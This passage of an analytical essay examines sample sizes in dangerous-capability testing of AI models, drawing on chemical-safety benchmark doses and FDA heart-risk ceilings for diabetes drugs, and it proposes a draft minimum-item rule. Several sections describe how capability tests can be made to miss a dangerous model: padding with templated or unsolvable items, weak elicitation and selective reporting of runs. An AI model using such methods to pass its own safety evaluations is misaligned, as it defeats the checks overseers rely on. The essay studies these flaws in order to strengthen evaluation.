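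The EPA first tried to remedy this by setting minimum group sizes, such as 20 animals per dose in tests for harm to developing offspring. Crump had called the situation "topsy-turvy" and remarked that many studies naturally use the minimum. He gave no count of such studies, but the economic models of applicant-run tests would predict this pattern.

### The benchmark dose

Crump proposed starting from a stated amount of harm instead of a significance test. The assessor chooses a small increase in the rate of illness, such as ten percentage points, fits a curve to the results at all the doses, and reads off the dose that causes this increase. The assessor then applies the safety factor to the lower end of that dose's confidence interval. A small study has a wide interval, so the lower end is lower and the company gets a stricter limit.

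A simple model of the invented study gives the chance of illness at dose d as 1 − exp(−q × d²), where q measures how poisonous the chemical is. The best-fitting curve reaches 10% at a dose of 15.6 mg in both versions. The one-sided 95% lower limit on that dose is 11.7 mg with ten animals per group and 13.6 mg with 50. Testing five times as many animals raises the company's limit by about 16%, whereas under the old method it halved the limit.

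The benchmark dose method does not always disadvantage applicants. Crump describes a company whose two-year study found weight loss at every dose, probably because the chemical made up so much of the animals' food. Because the study did not yield a no-effect level, the agency demanded another two-year study at lower doses, which only confirmed the curve the company already had. Using a fitted curve could have spared the company the expense and delay. The method's limits are also no stricter on average. *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework*, a review of both methods by the UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT), which advises the government on chemicals, cites a European finding that the lower limit on the benchmark dose coincides on average with the old no-effect level. So regulators could make small studies count against applicants without tightening the typical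 limit.

The EPA's guidance recommending the lower limit as the starting point came out 28 years after Crump's article and is not binding. It also keeps the no-effect level for studies whose data cannot support a curve. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (2022) takes the same position on the lower limit. It does not call for a general review of older assessments, but it again urges that the guidelines for animal tests be reconsidered. Those guidelines are still written by default for studies meant to detect a statistically significant effect, as COT noted in its February 2026 update. Laboratories therefore often test few doses, with many animals at each, although more doses would help to fit the curve.

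### Proving that a difference is absent

The general method behind such a change is non-inferiority testing. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference between two groups and rejects that assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it, so weak data leave it in place. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the new product is worse by at least a stated margin, and the applicant must provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. The applicant passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the safe side of the margin, which is the rule-out rule applied to a comparison of two groups.

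An equivalence test has an upper and a lower margin. Makers of generic drugs use it because a copy that releases too much of the active substance is as unacceptable as one that releases too little. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between the margins. For a capability threshold, only the upper margin matters, because a model far less capable than the limit is acceptable.

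Whether a drug passes depends on the margin, the increase in risk that it must be shown to stay below. If the margin is a 30% increase, or a risk ratio of 1.3, a confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.2 passes and one from 0.6 to 2.0 fails, although an ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case. An interval from 1.05 to 1.25 also passes, even though it shows that the drug does some harm, because the harm is within the margin. The regulator has to set the margin before anyone sees the data, since an applicant could otherwise argue for whatever margin its results happen to meet.

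### The FDA's ceilings for diabetes drugs

Drugs for type 2 diabetes win approval in the United States by lowering HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term sugar levels. Heart disease is the leading cause of death among these patients, and by 2008 there were several signs that some treatments made it worse. The FDA (2018), which approves American medicines, lists these signs in a background paper for its advisers. A combined analysis of 42 trials of rosiglitazone suggested 43% more heart attacks. With muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups. The risk ratio was 2.23, but with only 44 events the 95% interval ran from 1.07 to 4.66. If the true ratio had been 1.5, 44 events in two groups of equal size would have given a significant result only about 27% of the time.

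In December 2008 the agency moved the burden of proof to the companies. The new recommendations, in the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), apply to the ratio of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths with the drug to those without it. What a company has to do depends on the upper end of the 95% interval for that ratio:

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|
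| 1.8 or more | More heart data before it applies for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Approval possible, generally with a later trial to show that the upper end is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Approval possible, generally without a later heart trial |

The FDA added that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval were below 1.8. Under a pure non-inferiority test without this condition, an interval from 1.25 to 1.79 would meet the 1.8 ceiling even though it demonstrated a substantial harm.

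How much data the ceilings require follows from a short calculation. For rare events in two groups of equal size, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√D, where D is the total number of events in both groups. If the drug makes no difference, the number of events needed to get below a ceiling M with 90% power is about

D ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

This gives 122 events for a ceiling of 1.8 and about 611 for 1.3. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide aimed at the 1.8 ceiling, was designed to collect at least 122. If the drug raises the risk by 10%, a company needs about 1,500 events to meet the 1.3 ceiling, so even a small harm makes approval much more expensive.

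The table compares the number of events in the FDA's original reviews of three drugs with the number in later outcome trials, which companies ran to measure heart risk. The interval limits are calculated for equal groups and equal event rates, and show only what that much data could establish.

| Drug | Events in the original review | Upper end of interval if the rates were equal | Events in the outcome trial | Upper end of interval if the rates were equal |
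|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1.86 | 1,222 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1.89 | 1,302 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 2.52 | 621 | 1.17 |

None of the original reviews had enough events to get below 1.8, even with equal event rates. Event counts then rose more than thirtyfold. The comparison isn't exact, because the early events were counted as trial doctors reported them, while specialist committees checked each event in the outcome trials.

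Companies got more events partly by enrolling sicker patients. The main trials for liraglutide's original approval excluded people with significant cardiovascular disease. In SAVOR-TIMI, the outcome trial for saxagliptin, nearly 80% of the 16,492 patients had it. Healthy patients have few heart attacks, so a trial that enrolls them can fail to find a difference even with many participants. Similarly, a capability test can't distinguish between models if none of them can solve its items.

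Reversing the burden of proof still leaves some incentives to run a poor trial. If patients stop taking the drug, the two groups become more alike, which helps a company that has to show there is no difference. Suppose a drug raises heart risk by 50%. A trial with 122 events would still put the upper confidence limit on relative risk below 1.8 about 17% of the time. If half the patients quit and the measured increase shrinks to 25%, that chance rises to about 52%. Weak elicitation has the same effect in AI tests when the developer has to rule out a dangerous capability. The FDA's countermeasures were independent committees that judged events without knowing who had received the drug, a statistical plan written in advance, and data complete enough for the agency to check the analysis.

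### Ten years of large trials

By October 2018, eight drugs had completed an outcome trial under the guidance. None of the trials showed an excess of the main heart events, and some showed a reduction. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that such results led the FDA to approve Jardiance and Victoza for reducing cardiovascular death. The agency had approved thirteen new non-insulin drugs for the disease since 2008, so the ceilings did not stop development. Nobody knows how many drugs would have been developed without them.

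The trials took great effort. SAVOR-TIMI alone followed its patients for a median of 2.1 years, or roughly 35,000 patient-years in all. All eight results were clean, so a critic could fairly say that companies spent a decade excluding a danger that was not there. However, eight results are also a small sample. By the rule for a test without successes, they are compatible with up to 31% of such drugs being harmful, and they came from only three families of related drugs. Companies may also have abandoned their riskiest candidates early because they expected them to fail. A strict test is supposed to have this effect, which would leave no trace in the completed trials.

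The trials also found other harms. More patients on saxagliptin than on placebo were hospitalized for heart failure, and the difference was nominally significant. The increase with alogliptin was of similar size but not significant, and that trial was shorter and had half as many events. The FDA could not tell whether a longer trial would have confirmed the increase, so small samples remained a problem even in trials of thousands of people.

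At the October 2018 meeting the advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring outcome trials, according to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, though most of them wanted changes. In March 2020 the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance. Its replacement, the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), no longer asks every company to exclude a specific increase in heart risk. It sets minimum amounts of exposure to the new drug:

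- 4,000 patient-years in the final phase of trials, with 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two
- 500 patients with moderate to severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over the age of 65

The FDA still listed this document as a draft in May 2026.

The minimums are far below what the outcome trials delivered. SAVOR-TIMI, for example, gave about 17,000 patient-years on the drug. Meeting the minimums also gives less assurance about heart risk. If 1% of patients a year have a heart event and the control group is equally large, 4,000 patient-years on the drug yield about 80 events across both groups. Even a harmless drug would then typically have an upper confidence limit of about 1.55 for its risk ratio, which excludes 1.8 but not 1.3. The FDA can still ask for enough events to exclude a given risk when there are warning signs. The new approach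 leaves patients with more uncertainty about heart risk, which the agency could justify with ten years of results.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The lesson for AI testing is that the rule determines whom uncertainty counts against, and that companies respond when it counts against them. The diabetes trials are the best evidence for this, although the FDA also asked directly for longer trials and sicker patients, so the incentive does not account for the whole increase in data. The agency could also refuse approval. In chemical safety, regulators changed how they analyzed studies but left the test guidelines largely alone, and the studies changed less. An AI developer that adopts a rule-out rule for itself can drop it when the results become inconvenient, and its framework has no equivalent of an agency that withholds approval.

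Automated capability tests could use the lower-limit idea almost unchanged, replacing the lower limit with an upper limit on the model's success rate. If a model solves 2 of 20 items, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 28%. If it solves 20 of 200, the limit is 14%. With a threshold at 20%, the developer would get the model cleared by writing more items, just as the chemical company gets a higher limit by using more animals.

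The two-stage ceiling for diabetes drugs is harder to copy because it assumes that the same product will still be on sale when the later trial ends. A molecule does not change in two years, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, and hardly anyone would still be using either model by the end of a trial as long as SAVOR-TIMI. Pooling results across successive models would increase the sample size, and the FDA asked its advisers a similar question, whether the findings for one drug should count for others in its class. But a new AI model is usually more capable than the last, whereas a new drug in a class is not expected to be more dangerous. The FDA could therefore relax its rule as clean trials accumulated, while a clean test of last year's model is weak evidence about whether this year's has crossed a threshold.

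Drug regulators could also count the harm itself, because doctors largely agree on when a heart attack, stroke or death has happened. A capability test counts successes on a proxy task. The diabetes case shows the risk of relying on a proxy, since approval had rested on one, the blood sugar measure HbA1c. HbA1c is a sound guide to some complications of diabetes, but even a bigger trial would never have revealed a risk to the heart if it had measured only blood sugar.

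Drug and chemical regulators set their numbers partly by convention, which weakens the objection that there is no settled measure of harm from AI. In 2008, most of the FDA's advisers thought a ceiling between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable, and the agency chose 1.3. The EPA still has no guidance on how large an increase in illness to use when it sets a safe dose. Crump suspected that the safety factor of 100 was chosen partly because people have ten fingers. An AI regulator could likewise choose a margin and defend it. It would have more trouble correcting a bad choice, because drug regulators can watch for heart attacks after approval, while there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused with the help of AI.

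The hardest constraint is recruiting enough people. Millions of patients have type 2 diabetes, so companies could recruit them by the thousand. The laboratory trial of AI help for novices would have failed the FDA's old ceiling of 1.8, because its interval for the risk ratio reached 2.62. For a 90% chance of passing if the AI truly made no difference, the trial would have needed about 122 people to complete the main sequence of tasks, instead of nine. At the same success rate, that means around 2,000 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. Anthropic's threshold on novel weapons refers to a few hundred world-leading specialists, too few for a trial of that size even if all of them took part.

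## Reporting standards and proposals for minimum sample sizes

No regulator holds AI developers to limits like the FDA's ceilings for diabetes drugs. Since 2025, however, researchers, industry bodies and governments have published a good deal of advice on how to test for dangerous capabilities. Most of it recommends that developers report the size of their tests. Some of it recommends choosing that size with a power calculation, and one group of academics recommends a specific level of power.

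### Reporting the size of a test

STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three model reports, is the most detailed of the reporting standards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting automated tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Under the criteria that concern sample size, developers should report the number of distinct items, how they chose them if they used only part of a longer test, the number of runs, and a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval with its level. Developers should also publish the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, say whether they set those scores before the test, and state what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion.

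Compliance with STREAM is voluntary, and as the earlier comparison showed, no developer had fully complied in spring 2025. The standard also covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet it even if the underlying test is badly flawed, so a developer could comply fully when reporting a ten-item test.

Their own examples of good reporting allow the errors described earlier. In one, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The runs have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and 1.96 × 8.2 / √10 is about 5.1, so the interval reflects almost entirely the variation between runs. With this method, a model that answered each question the same way every time would get a zero-width interval, even on a 20-item test. Testing against a capability threshold requires an interval that also accounts for the choice of items,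 but a developer can satisfy the criterion without one.

In another example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory troubleshooting. This rule relies on the best estimate, although the example uses the phrase "ruling out". On a test with 48 questions (the number in a third example), a model with a true rate of 65% would score below 60% about one time in five. To exclude 60% with one-sided 95% confidence, the model would have to solve no more than 22 questions, or 46%. A later version of STREAM could fix this by asking developers to state the threshold as an upper confidence limit.

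McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and maximum scores to be the most informative statistics, since a single dangerous answer may matter more than many harmless ones. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of runs. With the figures above, the best of three runs would average about 54% and the best of ten about 60%. A developer that reports maximum scores can therefore make a model look weaker by running it fewer times, and readers can compare two maximums only if they know how many runs each came from.

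The criterion on what would have changed the conclusion is more demanding, because full credit also requires the report to say whether the developer registered its answer beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. In the criterion's example, a developer tells the British and American institutes that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices. Outsiders can calculate the power of such a rule. If a model truly meets exactly three of the conditions, and each measurement independently has an 80% chance of detecting this, the developer would raise the risk level only about half the time, ignoring false positives on the other two.

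STREAM does not fully cover uplift trials. In an appendix based on interviews with people who had run them, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that organizers be clear about what a trial does and doesn't have the power to show, especially when a lack of resources keeps it small. They also describe problems that reduce the effective number of participants. People who share a laboratory can contaminate one another's samples, and people who know each other may swap advice. If participants in the same group work in sets of eight that share equipment, and results within each set have a correlation of 0.1, a group of 76 provides about as much statistical information as 45 independent people. Participants assigned to work without AI may also use it at home, which makes the two groups more alike and a threshold crossing harder to detect.

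Governments have asked for less detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, advises evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, went a little further in July 2026 with its *Best Practice* for automated tests. The document asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run each item several times, and use a power analysis "where possible" to decide on the number of items. It also tells them to balance power against cost, one of three design principles it takes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's NIST AI 800-2. The document is addressed to third-party evaluators, is not binding, and does not cover uplift trials or the interpretation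 of results.

The network advises evaluators not to tune their instructions and tools on the items they use for the final score, because that would inflate the score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the score, which leaves 20 to 30 scored items on a 100-item test. Under the show-crossing rule of the worked example, the developer would then detect the 60% model 13% to 29% of the time, compared with 62% if it scored all 100. To score 160 items, the developer would need a test of about 530 to 800.

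The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. Developers can also avoid most of the loss by tuning on one half of the items and scoring the other, then swapping the halves. Every item then counts toward the score, and none is scored with settings that were tuned on it.

Anthropic published recommendations on 13 November 2026. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, they mostly concern the content of safety tests. Anthropic argues that single prompts and refusal rates can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. It recommends simulating conversations, with another model playing the user, and failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

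When a test uses long conversations, each conversation counts as one observation. If a model has a 1% chance of failing on each reply, it will fail in about 18% of conversations with 20 replies. An evaluator would need 15 conversations without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. That is 300 replies, about as many as a test with single prompts would need, so long conversations save no effort if the risk stays constant. They are more efficient if the risk grows as the user keeps pressing, and Anthropic's argument for them is based on this kind of failure.

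### Planning for power

A developer that discloses its sample size may still have chosen it for convenience. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers testing from design to documentation, with suggestions for both uplift trials and automated tests. RAND wrote it partly for companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models fall under the evaluation requirements of the EU's AI Act, but its suggestions are not themselves requirements.

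*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of its members' methods, describes three common types of assessment. A relative assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has a skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of the attack in a harmless form, with and without the model. The Forum says a threat simulation should aim for "sufficient statistical power to detect meaningful effects", but it doesn't say how much power is sufficient. It calls the overview a snapshot of current practice.

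The assessments run in sequence, which affects how much power each one needs. If the relative assessment cannot show that a model is safe enough, the developer moves on to the bottleneck assessment, and then perhaps to the threat simulation. A favorable result at any stage can therefore end the process. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold and each of three independent stages has an 80% chance of detecting this. All three will detect it only 51% of the time, compared with 86% if each stage has 95% power. The usual standard of 80% power comes from standalone studies and is too low for a chain of tests in which one miss is enough to clear the model.

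The Frontier Model Forum also recommends asking each question in several ways to check that the model's score doesn't depend on the phrasing. This is good practice, but 20 questions in five phrasings each still count as 20 items, not 100.

The strictest proposal is in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that uplift studies should put avoiding missed effects ahead of avoiding false alarms, the reverse of the usual priority in behavioral science, because missing a model that helps someone past a catastrophic threshold is worse. It measures uplift as the ratio U, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. It recommends that researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as U = 5, and recruit enough people for 95% power to detect it at the 5% significance level.

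The position paper also proposes that researchers be lenient in correcting for multiple tests and report uncorrected results beside the corrected ones, which would have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4 trial. When a result is not significant, it proposes that researchers run an equivalence test before they claim safety, much as companies had to under the FDA's old ceilings. No developer has to follow these proposals.

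The required sample size depends far more on the smallest effect a study aims to detect than on the level of power. The table assumes that 5% of people succeed without AI and uses a one-sided test at the 5% level with 95% power. The last column assumes that each participant spends up to 156 hours in the laboratory, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

| Smallest effect of concern | People per group | Participants' time |
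|---|---|---|
| U = 2 (success rises to 10%) | about 600 | about 187,000 hours |
| U = 3 (success rises to 15%) | about 190 | about 60,000 hours |
| U = 5 (success rises to 25%) | about 67 | about 21,000 hours |

The trial by Hong and colleagues was large enough for the example value of U = 5, although they called it underpowered. So a developer could meet the strictest published standard by declaring that only a fivefold effect matters. That value also doesn't suit every measure. The control group in the trial of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.37. If the highest possible score is 1, the ratio could never exceed 2.7, and a test for U = 5 would come out negative however good the model was.

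The ratio can also produce false alarms in small trials, which hurt the developer. When nobody in the control group succeeds, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that calls for the highest scrutiny. With ten people per group and a true success rate of 5% in both, nobody in the control group succeeds while at least one person with AI does in about one trial out of four. With 76 per group, this happens about 2% of the time.

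Vaccaro and colleagues consider misses worse than false alarms, which is also in some tension with their choice of 95% power and a 5% significance level, since these make the two errors equally likely. If they accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, the trial to detect a doubling would need about 340 people per group instead of 600, with the same 5% chance of a miss.

Some reviewers have asked Anthropic for larger samples, though it is free to decline their requests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about their use of its models, reframe the questions and offer more finely graded answers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1 encouraged Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants and to develop new tests for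 CB-2 with third parties. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for that threshold was the RNA design task, which Anthropic had introduced in May 2026.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to a legal requirement. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a way to comply. Companies that don't sign the Code must show compliance by other means. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the network notes in its July document.

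In ordinary research usage, a result has internal validity if it is true of what the study examined and does not come from a flaw in the method. It has external validity if it also holds outside the test, and it is reproducible if others can obtain it again. Power affects internal validity, because a study that would probably have missed an effect can't support the conclusion that there is none. But none of these terms sets a minimum sample size, so a developer with 20 items and a regulator who wants 200 could both claim to be asking for a valid test.

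Appendix 2.2 covers models that a developer claims are as safe as an earlier one, and it calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin". A wide safety margin is strict because it is a distance the developer has to keep, unlike the margin in a non-inferiority drug trial, which is more lenient the wider it is.

A confidence interval can determine how far below an old model a new one must score to show that it is no more capable. Suppose each model solves about half of the same 100 items, and the correlation between their item scores is 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then five points, so the new model must score about 8 points lower to show this with one-sided 95% confidence. The margin rises to about 16 points with 25 items and falls to about 4 with 400. If the EU's AI Office interpreted the margin this way, developers who used small tests would have to show a larger difference.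 If it accepted the same margin for every test, they would gain nothing from adding items.

Under this reading, a model exactly as capable as its predecessor would fail the comparison 95% of the time. Regulators could allow a small tolerance instead. With a tolerance of five points, a developer would need about 620 shared items to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally capable model is within it. The comparison should be with a fixed early model, so that small tolerances don't add up over successive models.

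California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. It lets developers design their own tests and sets no minimum number of items, runs or participants.

### A draft requirement

A rule with specific numbers could be stricter than "where possible" but less demanding than a full FDA-style regime. The draft below is for an automated test with the 50% threshold from the worked example, and it treats 60% as the lowest true success rate over the threshold that would be of concern.

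1. Before the first run, the developer registers the items, the threshold and the smallest crossing of concern with a government institute.
2. The test contains at least 268 independent items, or more if the items are related. Repeated runs of an item do not count as further items.
3. If the model solves 148 or more, it counts as over the threshold. If it solves 147 or fewer, it counts as below.
4. A developer with fewer items can clear a model only if the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is below 50%. Otherwise it applies the stricter safeguards until it has completed the test.

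The figure of 268 items comes from requiring 95% power to detect a 60% success rate against a 50% threshold, at a one-sided 5% level. A model with a true success rate of 50% solves 148 or more items only 5% of the time, and a model at 60% solves 147 or fewer only 5% of the time. Every possible result therefore either shows a success rate above 50% or excludes a rate of 60%. With 20 items, most results near the threshold do neither.

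The draft often clears models that are slightly over the threshold. A model with a true rate of 52% is cleared about 84% of the time, and a model at 55% half the time. A regulator who finds this unacceptable can move both numbers down by ten points, so that the test excludes 50% and a model at 40% is cleared 95% of the time. The developer still needs 268 items but has to score 120 or lower. The choice between the two versions depends on who should bear the uncertainty within the ten-point zone. For a capability that could lead to mass casualties, the case for the stricter version is strong.

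The fourth clause reduces the testing needed for weak models. A model that solves none of eight items has an upper limit of 31%, so the developer can stop there. The clause also covers a developer that has only 20 items. It can clear its model only if the model solves 5 or fewer, which a model with a true success rate of 60% would do about once in 600 tests.

Uplift trials need their own minimum sample size. A reasonable starting point is 95% power to detect a tripling of the success rate, which takes about 190 people per group at a 5% baseline. If a trial is smaller, the developer would have to show that the trial's confidence interval excludes a tripling, or else treat the model as if it gave that much help. The trial by Hong and colleagues would have excluded a tripling, since its confidence interval for the risk ratio ended at 2.62. It would have failed if the threshold were a doubling.

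### Objections

The most obvious objection is the cost of items. The contract-analysis test mentioned earlier cost about $2 million for 510 documents, so a 268-item test at the same price per item would cost about $1 million. That is a large sum for a university but a small one for a company that trains frontier models, and the company can reuse the items for several models as long as it keeps them out of the training data. For the uplift trial, 60,000 hours of participants' time at $20 an hour would cost $1.2 million, not counting laboratories, supervision and grading. These costs are a more serious problem for a small company, but one whose model is far behind the frontier can rely on the fourth clause or on a comparison with a stronger model that someone has already tested.

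Experts are harder to find than funding. If writing and checking an item takes two days of a specialist's time, 268 items take 536 days, or more than five weeks for a team of 20. That is feasible for virology in general. It may not be for CB-2, where the threshold refers to a few hundred people in the world, and a trial with 190 of them in each group is not feasible. Setting a lower minimum for such cases would again give the weakest test to the capability that is hardest to measure. Under the draft, the developer would instead apply the safeguards unless a small test excluded the capability. Developers would object that they could then never clear a strong model for CB-2. This is a real drawback, but it results from the limited evidence available, not from the sample size calculation.

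Secrecy is a weak reason for not reporting sample sizes, since knowing the number of items doesn't help an attacker, but it is a better reason for withholding the items themselves. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include its statement in the model report. Vaccaro and colleagues want the institutes to host a secure register where independent reviewers examine the plan of an uplift study before data collection begins. Neither proposal addresses OpenAI's concern that each additional participant in a planning trial learns something about biological threats. A trial with 380 people exposes almost four times as many as OpenAI's did. The sample size requirement should therefore apply to trials with harmless substitutes, even though McCaslin and colleagues report that these may imitate the threat imperfectly.

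Delay is the strongest objection to large trials. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves warn that requiring a new study at every stage could halt testing and leave policymakers regulating outdated models. They suggest using a regression to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passes a set level.

The sample size of such a regression is the number of trials. With ten past trials and three benchmarks, it would have to estimate four coefficients from ten noisy points, and the newest model would usually lie beyond all of them, where predictions are least reliable. A simpler approach would be to run one large trial on the most capable model of a period. Developers would then have to show with automated items that later models are no more capable than that one. Automated tests cause little delay if the developer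 prepares the items before it finishes training the model, which the registration clause encourages.

Developers can meet any minimum sample size by padding the test. They can easily write 268 items by varying 20 templates. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 between items from the same template, which would make the 268 items equivalent to only 26 independent ones, so the rule has to count effective items. Developers can also add items that no model could solve. If 60 of the 268 items are impossible, a model that solves 60% of the rest averages 125 successes and almost never reaches 148. Registering the items in advance helps only if someone inspects them, and the inspector should ask for evidence that qualified people can solve each one.

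Easy items make it harder to detect a difference between a model and human experts. If everyone solves half the items, a 20-point gap on the other half shrinks to 10 points overall, and detecting it takes roughly four times as many items. A count of only the items that some earlier models or people solved and others failed would be harder to manipulate than a count of all items. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends that comparisons between models use tests that still distinguish between them.

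The last objection is that exact numbers convey false precision. Nobody knows whether 60% on a proxy test corresponds to a dangerous level of help, so requiring 268 items to distinguish 60% from 50% may seem absurd. More items also don't correct for weak elicitation. If testers elicit a score of only 50% from a model that could achieve 65%, the 268-item test clears the model 95% of the time, and the mistaken result carries the institute's registration number.

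The objection is a sound warning about what the number means, but a less convincing argument for small tests, which have the same proxy and elicitation problems and more sampling error. A report should describe the interval as covering sampling error only, and list the elicitation gap separately with its own evidence. A regulator could also reject the test unless the developer shows that its methods bring out the ability in a model known to have it, as Kaur recommends.

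### Alternatives to a fixed minimum

The table compares the draft with other ways to handle uncertainty for the two models in the worked example. "Cleared" means the model counts as below the threshold.

| Design | Items used | 60% model wrongly cleared | 40% model wrongly held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-crossing rule, 20 items | 20 | 87% | 0.2% |
| Safety margin: score must be below 40%, 20 items | 20 | 2% | 58% |
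| Rule-out rule, 20 items | 20 | 0.2% | 87% |
| Draft requirement | 268 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Draft requirement, stricter version | 268 | under 0.1% | 5% |
| Draft requirement, tested sequentially | about 130 for the 60% model, 50 for the 40% model | about 5% | under 0.1% |

A safety margin protects the public without any new test items. Lowering the pass mark from 50% to 40% reduces the chance of clearing the 60% model from 13% under the best-estimate rule to 2%. But a fixed margin doesn't reward developers for running larger tests, since a model whose true rate is 40% would fail about half the time even with 1,000 items. A margin that narrows as the sample grows solves this, and a margin of 1.645 standard errors is in effect a rule-out rule. A fixed margin is still useful for errors that don't shrink with the sample, such as weak elicitation, and a regulator can add one to the draft.

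The rule-out rule limits misses without a minimum sample size. It wrongly clears a model on the threshold at most 5% of the time at any sample size, and developers have their own reason to add items. A regulator who can impose this rule firmly could therefore drop most of the draft. The minimum matters where developers keep a show-crossing rule, because nothing else prevents an empty test from clearing a model there. It also guards against a developer running several small tests and reporting the one that went well, provided the register covers every attempt.

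Sequential testing is more an improvement to the draft than a replacement for it. It achieves the same error rates with an average of about 130 items for a model scoring 50% or 60%, about 215 for a model at 55%, where the decision is hardest, and about 50 for a model at 40%. The developer still has to prepare a large stock of items, because any single test may need far more than the average. Uplift trials benefit less because their participants may all take part at the same time. Hong and colleagues ran their participants through the same eight weeks, so by the time the first results came in, it would have been too late to reduce the number of participants.

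Tests run by institutes could address the shortage of items and experts, and they would take the choice of sample size away from developers, who gain from a favorable verdict. An institute could use one private set of items to test every developer's models. This wouldn't increase the number of items for any one model, but it would divide the cost. It would also provide data from many models, which a single developer lacks, on how difficult each item is and how strongly related items are correlated. The effective count in the draft depends on this information.

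The savings are larger for uplift trials because several models can share a control group. Testing five models separately with 190 people per group takes 1,900 people, and testing them against one control group takes 1,140. If the members of the shared control group happen to be unusually skilled, however, a regulator would underestimate how much all five models help. Making the control group larger than the others reduces this risk.

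Institutes also have limits. The network acknowledges that third-party evaluators are often short of resources, but does not settle which parts of its advice they should prioritize in that case. Its document excludes agent tests and expert assessments, so members don't yet have a common standard for the kinds of evidence behind developers' most difficult judgments. If a shared set of test items leaked into training data, it would be spoiled for every developer. Institutes depend on access to models, too. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and time for three tasks of its own, so a minimum number of items would have to come with a minimum period of access.
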